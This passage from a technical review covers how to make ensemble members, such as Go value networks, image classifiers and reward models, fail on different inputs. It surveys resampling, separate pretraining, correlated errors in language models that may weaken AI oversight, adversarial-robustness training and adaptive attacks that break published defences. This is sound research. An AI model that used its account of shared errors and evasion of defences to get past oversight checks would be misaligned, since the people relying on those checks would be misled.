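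Suppose two value networks each give the right sign on 80 of 100 positions. The share of positions on which exactly one network is wrong is zero if they fail on the same 20 positions, and 40% if their failures never overlap. If their failures are independent, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. For networks of equal accuracy, the correlation between their failures is 1 − (observed share / share expected under independence). An observed share of 8% therefore gives a correlation of 1 − 8/32, or 0.75.

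The share also rises when one network is less accurate. If a third network fails on the same 20 positions as the first and on 20 others, exactly one of the two is right on 20% of positions, but the third is never right where the first is wrong. The main comparison therefore includes only the 50 networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%. The correlations in the table follow from the shares and the networks' accuracies.

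| Main difference from the base network | Networks | Exactly one right (%) | Correlation between failures | Accuracy of the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 8.5 | 0.76 | 77.3 |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 26 | 8.5–11.3 | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5 |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7 | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7 |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8 | 0.65–0.66 | 77.9–78.4 |
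| Training data | 4 | 12.5–23.0 | 0.37–0.65 | 79.7–83.4 |

The best pair combined the base network with ALIGN, which learned to match images from the web with their captions. ALIGN alone was 75.5% accurate, but the pair reached 83.4%. The two networks were both wrong on about 13% of images, compared with 19% for the base network and its reseeded copy. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 6%, so even this pair shared many errors.

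When exactly one network was right, the pair with ALIGN also gave the correct answer more often, roughly 80% of the time compared with roughly 60% for the reseeded pair. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that networks trained on different data tended to be more confident on the images that only they classified correctly. CLIP, another network trained on captions, did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on nature, whereas reseeded networks did not specialise in this way.

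The ranking in the table is less clear than it looks, because the groups overlap. A network with different training data usually had a different architecture and objective too. Two results come closer to separating these effects. SimCLR, trained on the same ImageNet photographs with a different objective, had a share of 12.8%. A vision transformer first trained on a larger collection of labelled ImageNet photographs had a share of 12.5%. Another vision transformer, trained only on the usual photographs and labels, had a higher share than either, 14.7%. The three largest shares all came from CLIP and ALIGN networks, which differed in both objective and data. The results are therefore better evidence for changing several things at once than for changing the data alone.

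Shared labels may also make errors more alike. One version of CLIP classified images by comparing them with the names of the classes, and its failures had a correlation of 0.40 with the base network's. Fitting a final layer to the ImageNet labels raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 85.0% and the correlation to about 0.50. This is only one network, and the change in accuracy may also have affected the correlation.

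Making a network worse can also make it different without helping the ensemble. The most extreme change in training settings raised the share to 11.3%, but that pair was slightly less accurate than the reseeded one. A weaker member can still be useful if its training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy raised accuracy from the base network's 76.2% to 77.7%.

### Why resampling often disappoints

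Resampling also gives members different data, but each sample comes from the same source. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues had already compared it with random seeds in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), using four combinations of image dataset and network. Their resampled members all started from the same weights, and their ensembles had four members for CIFAR and five for ImageNet.

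| Images and network | Accuracy of one network (%) | Ensemble accuracy, seeds (%) | Ensemble accuracy, resampling (%) | All members wrong, seeds (%) | All members wrong, resampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 26.4 | 32.2 |

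Varying the seeds gave a more accurate ensemble than resampling every time, and combining the two was still worse than varying the seeds alone. The last two columns matter most for shared errors. Resampling never noticeably reduced the share of images that every member misclassified, and in two cases it increased that share by several percentage points.

Lee and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy to missing examples. In M random draws from M examples, the chance of drawing a given one at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M, which gives the 63% mentioned earlier when M is large. To check whether duplicates were the cause instead, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on 63% of the examples without duplicates, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The accuracy each member lost by training on fewer distinct examples therefore outweighed what the ensemble regained from the added variety.

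Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that resampled ensembles were no better than simpler ones even after adjusting for the share of distinct examples, so missing examples do not fully explain why resampling failed to help. Large random samples from the same source may be too similar for networks to learn different things from them.

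Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on problems with little noise in the labels. In their analysis of linear models, each member learns from every example, but with different random noise added to the labels. Adding this noise improved the ensemble's uncertainty estimates when the amount of noise already in the labels varied from input to input. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also uses resampling to estimate uncertainty, on the grounds that the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble comes only from randomness in training.

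This objection could matter for value networks, because game results are much noisier in some positions than in others. In a game without draws, the variance of a single result is 1 for a balanced position but 0.04 for a position with an average result of +0.98. Resampling might therefore give a more useful measure of disagreement in games than it did with photographs. It would still not correct false labels, such as those from the 1,000 misplayed ring games in the earlier example.

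### Separate pretraining

Training often has a long general stage (pretraining) followed by a shorter one on the final task (fine-tuning). An ensemble takes less compute to train if its members share pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the drawbacks of this sharing for reward models, which score a language model's answers much as a value network scores positions. They pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each five times on human preferences, with a different seed each time. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

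The reward models were then used to choose the best of many generated summaries. With the largest networks, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases. Averaging five reward models from the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five separately pretrained ones raised it to 90%.

A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. When the judge was a language model that had not trained on these preferences, separate pretraining again led to better summaries, but it made no significant difference to the quality of the replies chosen in a dialogue. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, separate pretraining made little difference.

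The pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text each network was trained on, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. In either case, members that branch off late from one network seem to keep some of its errors. Five value networks trained further from the same KataGo checkpoint would probably be more alike than five started from random weights, even if each then played its own games.

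### Do better networks make more similar errors?

Differences between members might matter less as the members improve. The share of inputs on which exactly one network is right cannot settle this, because two networks with 99% accuracy can differ in this way on at most 2% of inputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

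κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues also use the models' probabilities and count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

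One study divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. On two large sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not explain most of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that replacing the transformer architecture with Mamba might not be enough to make the models' mistakes less similar.

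Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

With other factors held constant, pairs from the same company agreed 7 percentage points more often in the larger collection, and pairs with the same architecture agreed 8 points more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often in the larger collection and 13 in the smaller one. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. One such pair, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

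Some of the trend with accuracy could come from errors in the answer keys. A weak model makes many real mistakes, but a very accurate one may be marked wrong mostly where the key is wrong. Two such models would then agree with each other and disagree with the key, so the key's errors would look like errors the models share, as noise in a reference value does. The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

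Two value networks that both get the sign wrong always give the same wrong answer, so the share of identical wrong answers is not informative for them. The simpler κ, which counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, would work wherever a solver can supply the correct result. It could show whether stronger programs increasingly misjudge the same positions. This might happen, because more training on ordinary self-play removes errors on common positions first and leaves errors on positions that no member's games reach.

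### Choices for a game program

Changing only the seed takes the least compute, since every member can train on the same stored games. Members with different architectures can also share those games, but they then learn from the same false labels. Separate self-play runs give each member its own labels, but the vision-transformer Go program still misjudged rings even though it had its own games and a different architecture.

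Changing where the games start is closer to giving an image classifier a different kind of data. One member might start some of its games from random legal positions, another from puzzles and a third from positions in human games. Suppose, as in the first section, that each of two members gives the wrong sign on 40% of the positions in its rarest tenth and nowhere else. If they have the same rarest tenth and fail independently within it, both are wrong on 1.6% of all positions. If their rarest tenths do not overlap, they are never both wrong. The members need different starting positions because giving them all the same new mixture might make each one more accurate but would leave them with the same gaps. The member trained on the relevant positions must also outweigh the others in the average, or at least disagree with them enough to give a warning.

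Varying the opponents could expose members to plans that their own copies never try, but only opponents that attack rings competently would correct the labels. Such opponents may take a lot of compute to train, and a member that plays many games against them has fewer games for learning ordinary play.

Besides the winner, a network can learn to predict the final score or which player will own each point of the board. Ownership labels might help because they show which groups survived, while the result is a single number for the whole board. But if the attacker failed to capture a lost ring, the ownership label will also show the ring as alive. KataGo already predicts score and ownership, and it still has the weakness. Members might vary more if only some of them made these predictions. If a member derives its value from a predicted score, the program must first convert that score to the scale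 from −1 to +1, or the members may disagree only because their scales differ.

The ratings in the table are judgements of how likely each change is to make members' errors on ordinary positions less alike. They all rely on inference, because none of the game experiments described so far compared members' value errors while matching their accuracy. "Untested" means that those experiments did not compare teams with and without the change.

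| Difference between members | Evidence from other networks | Evidence from games | Extra cost per member | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, same games | Smallest effect in classifiers, but still useful | Untested | One training run on stored games | High for a small effect |
| Resampled games | Worse than seeds in classifiers, possibly useful with noisy labels | Untested | About the same as for a seed | Low |
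| Architecture, same games | Moderate effect in classifiers | A small and a large NoGo network played better together, but averaging may not be the reason | One training run and some design work | Moderate |
| Separate self-play run | Separate pretraining helped some reward models | Three AlphaZeros solved more puzzles as a team | A full self-play run | Moderate |
| Starting positions | Largest effects in classifiers with different data and objectives | Untested between members | A full self-play run | Moderate |
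| Opponents | Only the general effect of different data | Untested between members | A full self-play run and the opponents' training | Low |
| Score or ownership as well as winner | Moderate effect of different objectives, from two classifiers | Untested between members | Small if the stored games include final boards | Low |
| Several of these together | The three strongest results in classifiers | Untested as a way to separate value errors | At least that of the most expensive part | Moderate |

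A designer with a fixed budget may have to choose between many similar members and a few very different ones. Suppose that value errors were as correlated as the classifiers' failures and that all members were equally accurate. By the formula in the theory section, two networks as different as the ResNet-50 and ALIGN, with a correlation of 0.37, would be equivalent to 1.5 independent members. Reseeded networks, with a correlation of 0.76, would be equivalent to at most 1.3, however many were added. In a game program, the second of the two different networks might need its own self-play run, whereas the reseeded networks could share one.

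## Training members to fail differently, and attacks on the whole ensemble

Varying the data or architecture leaves to chance how differently two networks err. Researchers have also tried to train for the difference directly, by adding a loss term that grows when members resemble each other. They tested most of these methods on CIFAR-10, with a limit on how far an attacker may change each colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1.

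Some tests use only attacks transferred from a different network or from a single member, while in others the attacker has access to every member. An ensemble that resists transferred attacks may still fail under an attack on all its members, as the joint attack on the linear models A and C showed.

### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced a method called ADP (adaptive diversity promoting). It lets all members agree on the correct class but encourages them to divide the remaining probability differently. For a photograph of a dog, one member might give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while another gives 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 each to "plane", "truck" and "cat". An attack that pushes the first member towards "frog" should then be less likely to push the second one the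 same way. The training loss is:

sum of the members' ordinary losses − α · (entropy of the averaged prediction) − β · log D

To compute D, the method takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales them to a vector of length 1. D is the squared volume that these vectors span. It is 1 if they are all at right angles to each other and 0 if two of them are identical.

Pang and colleagues attacked ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks directly, using ten gradient steps. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

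| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.01 | Changes up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Entropy term only | 93.3 | 43.2 | 26.8 |
| Full ADP | 93.4 | 48.4 | 30.4 |

Most of the gain came from the entropy term, which rewards a less confident average prediction. This term does not directly require members to differ, although they did differ more. With five members instead of three, ADP raised accuracy only from 37.4% to 44.2% at the 0.01 limit.

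ADP cannot work for a value network in a game without draws. There is only one wrong outcome, so every member's scaled vector is the single number 1, and D is always zero. If a draw counts as a third outcome, D can be positive for two members but not for three.

### Different gradients

Attacks tend to transfer when two networks' gradients point in similar directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, therefore penalise the cosine of the angle between members' gradients. Their gradient alignment loss, or GAL, is:

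GAL = log [sum over all pairs of exp(cosine between the pair's gradients)]

The exponential gives the most similar pairs the most weight. Training minimises the average ordinary loss plus 0.5 · GAL.

The tests covered only transferred attacks. The attacker trained a separate ensemble of five networks with the same architectures and data, and used it to create the altered images. The table shows accuracy under an attack that takes gradient steps with momentum, one of the strongest tested.

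| Ensemble | No attack | Changes up to 0.03 | Changes up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20s, ordinary | 88.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Five ResNet-20s, GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Mixed architectures, ordinary | 89.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Mixed architectures, GAL | 88.2 | 42.4 | 7.1 |

GAL helped a lot against small changes but very little against large ones. Mixing architectures without GAL gave almost no protection, at least when the attacker used the same mixture. For the ResNet-20s, training on adversarial images from one fixed extra network worked better than GAL, giving 66.5% accuracy at the 0.03 limit.

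A short calculation shows what different gradients can do against an attack on the ensemble itself. Suppose that each of M members' outputs has a gradient of length 1, and any two gradients have cosine c. The gradient of the average output then has length:

√(c + (1 − c)/M)

This is the formula for the standard deviation of an averaged error, with c in place of ρ. For five members with c = 0.6, the length is 0.82, so an attacker needs a change about 1.2 times as long as for one network. With c = 0, the factor is 2.2, as in the linear example. The lowest cosine that all pairs can have at once is −1/(M − 1), or −0.25 for five members. At that cosine the average gradient is zero, so a very small change has almost no effect on the average.

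But this holds only at the input where the gradients cancel. They may line up again a short distance away, and an attacker who takes several steps can find where they do. *TRS* (2021) therefore penalises gradients that change quickly from one input to the next, as well as similar gradients, for each pair of members. If the gradients change slowly, a difference between them at a training image should persist in the images around it.

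### Different fragile features

*DVERGE* (2020) targets the features that make attacks transfer. Given a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, for example, the method slightly alters the cat photograph until one layer of member j responds to it much as it does to the dog. The altered photograph still looks like a cat to a person, and the method trains every other member to classify it as a cat. The loss for member i, as given in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), is the sum, over all other members j, of i's ordinary classification loss on images altered for j. This training teaches each member not to rely on the fragile features that mislead the others.

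In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared these methods by attacking the ensemble itself, with changes of up to 0.031. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, some of which don't use gradients.

| Method | No attack | 20 gradient steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| GAL | 79.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
| TRS | 80.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| DVERGE | 85.4 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
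| Li and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

ADP does slightly better than TRS against the gradient attack, but AutoAttack reverses their order. The percentages do not show how much the diversity terms contributed, because all the ensembles also trained on adversarial images and the comparison has no single network trained that way. Li and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well. Their method gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree, rather than pushing members apart.

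### Smoother networks share more attacks

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how sensitive it is, since moving the input by a distance d can change the output by at most L · d. Lowering L makes a single network harder to fool, but *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that it also makes attacks transfer more often between ensemble members. This happened in three ResNet-18 networks when the limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant was lowered.

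Their explanation starts from the fact that an attack moving an input by at most ε can change each network's loss by at most L · ε, so the gap between two networks' losses can grow by at most 2 · L · ε. With L · ε = 0.2, a gap of 0.1 on ordinary images can become at most 0.5 on attacked ones. Halving L reduces that maximum to 0.3. Smooth networks must therefore respond more alike, although the bound does not determine whether both will be right or both wrong.

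A higher transfer rate does not necessarily make the ensemble weaker. The rate counts only attacks that fooled the first network, on images that both networks had classified correctly. Suppose that attacks fool the first network on 40% of these images and half of those attacks transfer, so both networks fail on 20%. If smoothing cuts the 40% to 20% but raises the transfer rate to 80%, both fail on 16%.

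LOTOS is designed to keep the benefit of smoothness without the extra transfer. It finds the input directions that a layer of one network amplifies most, and adds a penalty to the loss if the corresponding layer of another network amplifies them too. This penalty is easiest to interpret in the first layer, where both networks receive the same image, because deeper layers receive each network's own learned features.

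Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that LOTOS gave ResNet-18 ensembles a gain of 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and 10.7 points when combined with earlier methods. The 6-point gain was measured against attackers without access to the ensemble's weights, so it is evidence only about transferred attacks.

### A guarantee against every small change

Certified methods replace the search for attacks with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the program classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class appears with probability p above one half, then no change of Euclidean length below R can alter the answer, where:

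R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every member, apart from a small chance of error in estimating p.

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) apply this to ensembles of five networks, varying the amount of noise in training to make the members less alike. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method classifies correctly with a guarantee at the given radius, for σ = 0.25. Both CEAR versions shown weight the members by their certified accuracy.

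| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single smoothed network | 76 | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| Earlier weighted ensemble | 77 | 61 | 46 | 30 |
| CEAR, same noise level | 79 | 65 | 47 | 31 |
| CEAR, varied noise levels | 76 | 63 | 49 | 36 |

The earlier ensemble already had most of the gain over a single network. Varying the noise lowered results by two or three points at small radii and raised them by five at the largest. The guarantees are also modest. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.031 moves the image a distance of about 1.7. At a radius of 1.75, the best result was 10%, using stronger noise that lowered ordinary accuracy to 47%.

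Sadig and colleagues also ran actual attacks, aimed at one member at a time. With changes of up to 0.03, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time across the ensemble. This is a transfer rate, and only the certified figures cover an attack on the whole ensemble.

A guarantee with a radius of 0.75 would be of little use in Go. If a program represents each stone as a 1 in a grid of zeros, adding one stone moves the input a distance of at least 1, so the guarantee covers no other position. A radius large enough to include other positions would guarantee the same answer for positions that may have different results.

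### Claims that failed under adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. It also recommends measuring accuracy against the best attack for each image. If one attack fools 40 images out of 100 and another fools 40 different ones, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but 20% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

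Ensembles have repeatedly done worse in such tests than in their original evaluations. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combinations of defences, two with components designed to work together and one with independent components. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with small changes to the images. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ensembles that transform the input in different ways.

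Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented thirteen published defences, including ADP. The original evaluations of these defences had attempted adaptive attacks, but incompletely. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. ADP's 30.4% is therefore the ensemble's accuracy under one particular attack, and a different attack could lower it.

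A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines predictions from several layers of one network. It seemed more credible because it had done well against AutoAttack and because the changes that fooled it looked meaningful to people, which suggested that the attacks were working properly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that it was much less robust than claimed. Its gradients were a poor guide for the attacks, which stopped without finding nearby images that would have fooled the network, a problem known as gradient masking. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had also produced meaningful-looking changes and failed under adaptive attack.

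The AutoAttack column in the comparison by Li and colleagues may therefore be too favourable as well. Results against even a strong attack are hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker knew. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, train several small filters to have different gradients and place them in front of one fixed network. They report 74.3% accuracy against AutoAttack on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255, but the attacker in that test knew the network and not the filters. They say the method also does better than others in adaptive tests, but their theorem about different gradients concerns an attack built on a single filter.

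Gradient masking would give a Go program no protection against an opponent that learns from wins and losses, as the cyclic adversary did.

### When forced disagreement does harm

Training members to make different predictions can also make the ensemble worse on ordinary inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers with added loss terms that rewarded or penalised differences in the members' predictions. Rewarding differences improved ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8. With larger networks, such as ResNet-18, it consistently made the ensemble worse because the members lost more accuracy than averaging recovered. Penalising differences did little harm to large networks and sometimes helped.

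Abe and colleagues attribute much of the damage to inputs that the members already classify correctly and confidently, which for a large network are most inputs. The same problem arises with game values. If the true value is 0.4, two members can output 0.2 and 0.6, and their average is still correct. But if the position is a certain win, no member can output more than +1, so any disagreement puts the average below the correct value. For example, outputs of +1 and +0.6 average +0.8.

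They also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using larger networks helped far more, even though larger networks differed less from each other. These results concern average performance without an attacker, where rare shared errors have little effect. The study also did not cover penalties on gradients or internal features, so it is not direct evidence against GAL, TRS or LOTOS.

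### Disagreement only on chosen inputs

One way to avoid this harm is to let members agree on the training data and demand disagreement elsewhere. A method called "Agree to Disagree", or A2D, does this with unlabelled images from outside the training set. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, give its loss for a pair of members. If p and q are the probabilities that the two give to the class the first one predicts, the loss is:

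−log [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

With p = q = 0.9 the loss is 1.71, and with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 it is 0.20.

The paper's own version, SED, needs no outside images. It trains members to disagree more on training images where the ensemble's loss is high. To save computation, it compares one random pair of members at each training step and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, one network scored 37.9%, and fifty members that differed only in their seeds scored 38.8%. Five members trained with SED scored 43.0%, and fifty scored 50.6%.

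Members sometimes disagreed on ordinary images as well as hard ones. Rubinstein and colleagues counted how many different classes five members predicted for each image. In the version that best detected images of unfamiliar subjects, the average was 1.36 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 4.68 on iNaturalist, which is close to the ideal pattern. In the version that best detected corrupted images, it was 5.00 even on ordinary photographs. At most one of five different answers can be right, so the members' average accuracy on those photographs was at most about 20%. Together they could still detect corrupted images, because a finer measure of their differences was higher on those images, but such members would be too inaccurate to use individually as evaluators.

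### What value networks would need

None of these experiments used game positions, but the A2D loss has a simple equivalent for values. In a game without draws, converting the values to winning probabilities gives this loss for two members:

−log [(1 − v₁v₂)/2]

It is lowest when one member outputs +1 and the other −1. On every position chosen for disagreement, one of the two would be confidently wrong. Their average would be 0, so the training could turn a shared false value into a warning but would not supply the right value. The training would also cause false alarms on strange positions that both members would otherwise judge correctly.

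SED's way of choosing inputs would probably miss the worst errors. A balanced position correctly valued at 0 has an average squared error of 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 misplayed ring games, a member that outputs +0.9 has an average squared error of 0.19 against the recorded results. The method would therefore push members to disagree more on balanced positions than on the misjudged rings.

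The designer would instead need a separate supply of strange but legal positions. Random moves produce many of them, but members might learn to disagree about chaotic boards and still agree about rings. Games played by a trained adversary contain more relevant positions. But Tseng and colleagues' defenders learned to resist one kind of ring and then lost to another, so the supply would have to cover more than the latest attack.

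Checking whether the disagreement loss worked requires positions whose true results are known, although training with it does not. Solvers can provide these results on small boards. On a full board, a program's own search is unreliable for rings, since KataGo failed on them even with a billion visits. A designer could instead start from positions where the next move captures a ring and decides the game, then step back one move at a time, checking at each step that the defender has no escape. These searches stay short because they end in a position whose result is already known. The decisive mistake in the cyclic attack comes shortly before the capture, so a modest number of steps would reach useful positions.

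Once the true results are available, however, the members can train on them. A fair test would compare two ensembles trained on the same strange positions, one with the disagreement loss and the other with the correct labels. It would then evaluate both on a different family of strange positions and against an opponent trained against the whole ensemble. Forcing members to disagree is justified only if the first ensemble does better in at least one of these evaluations.
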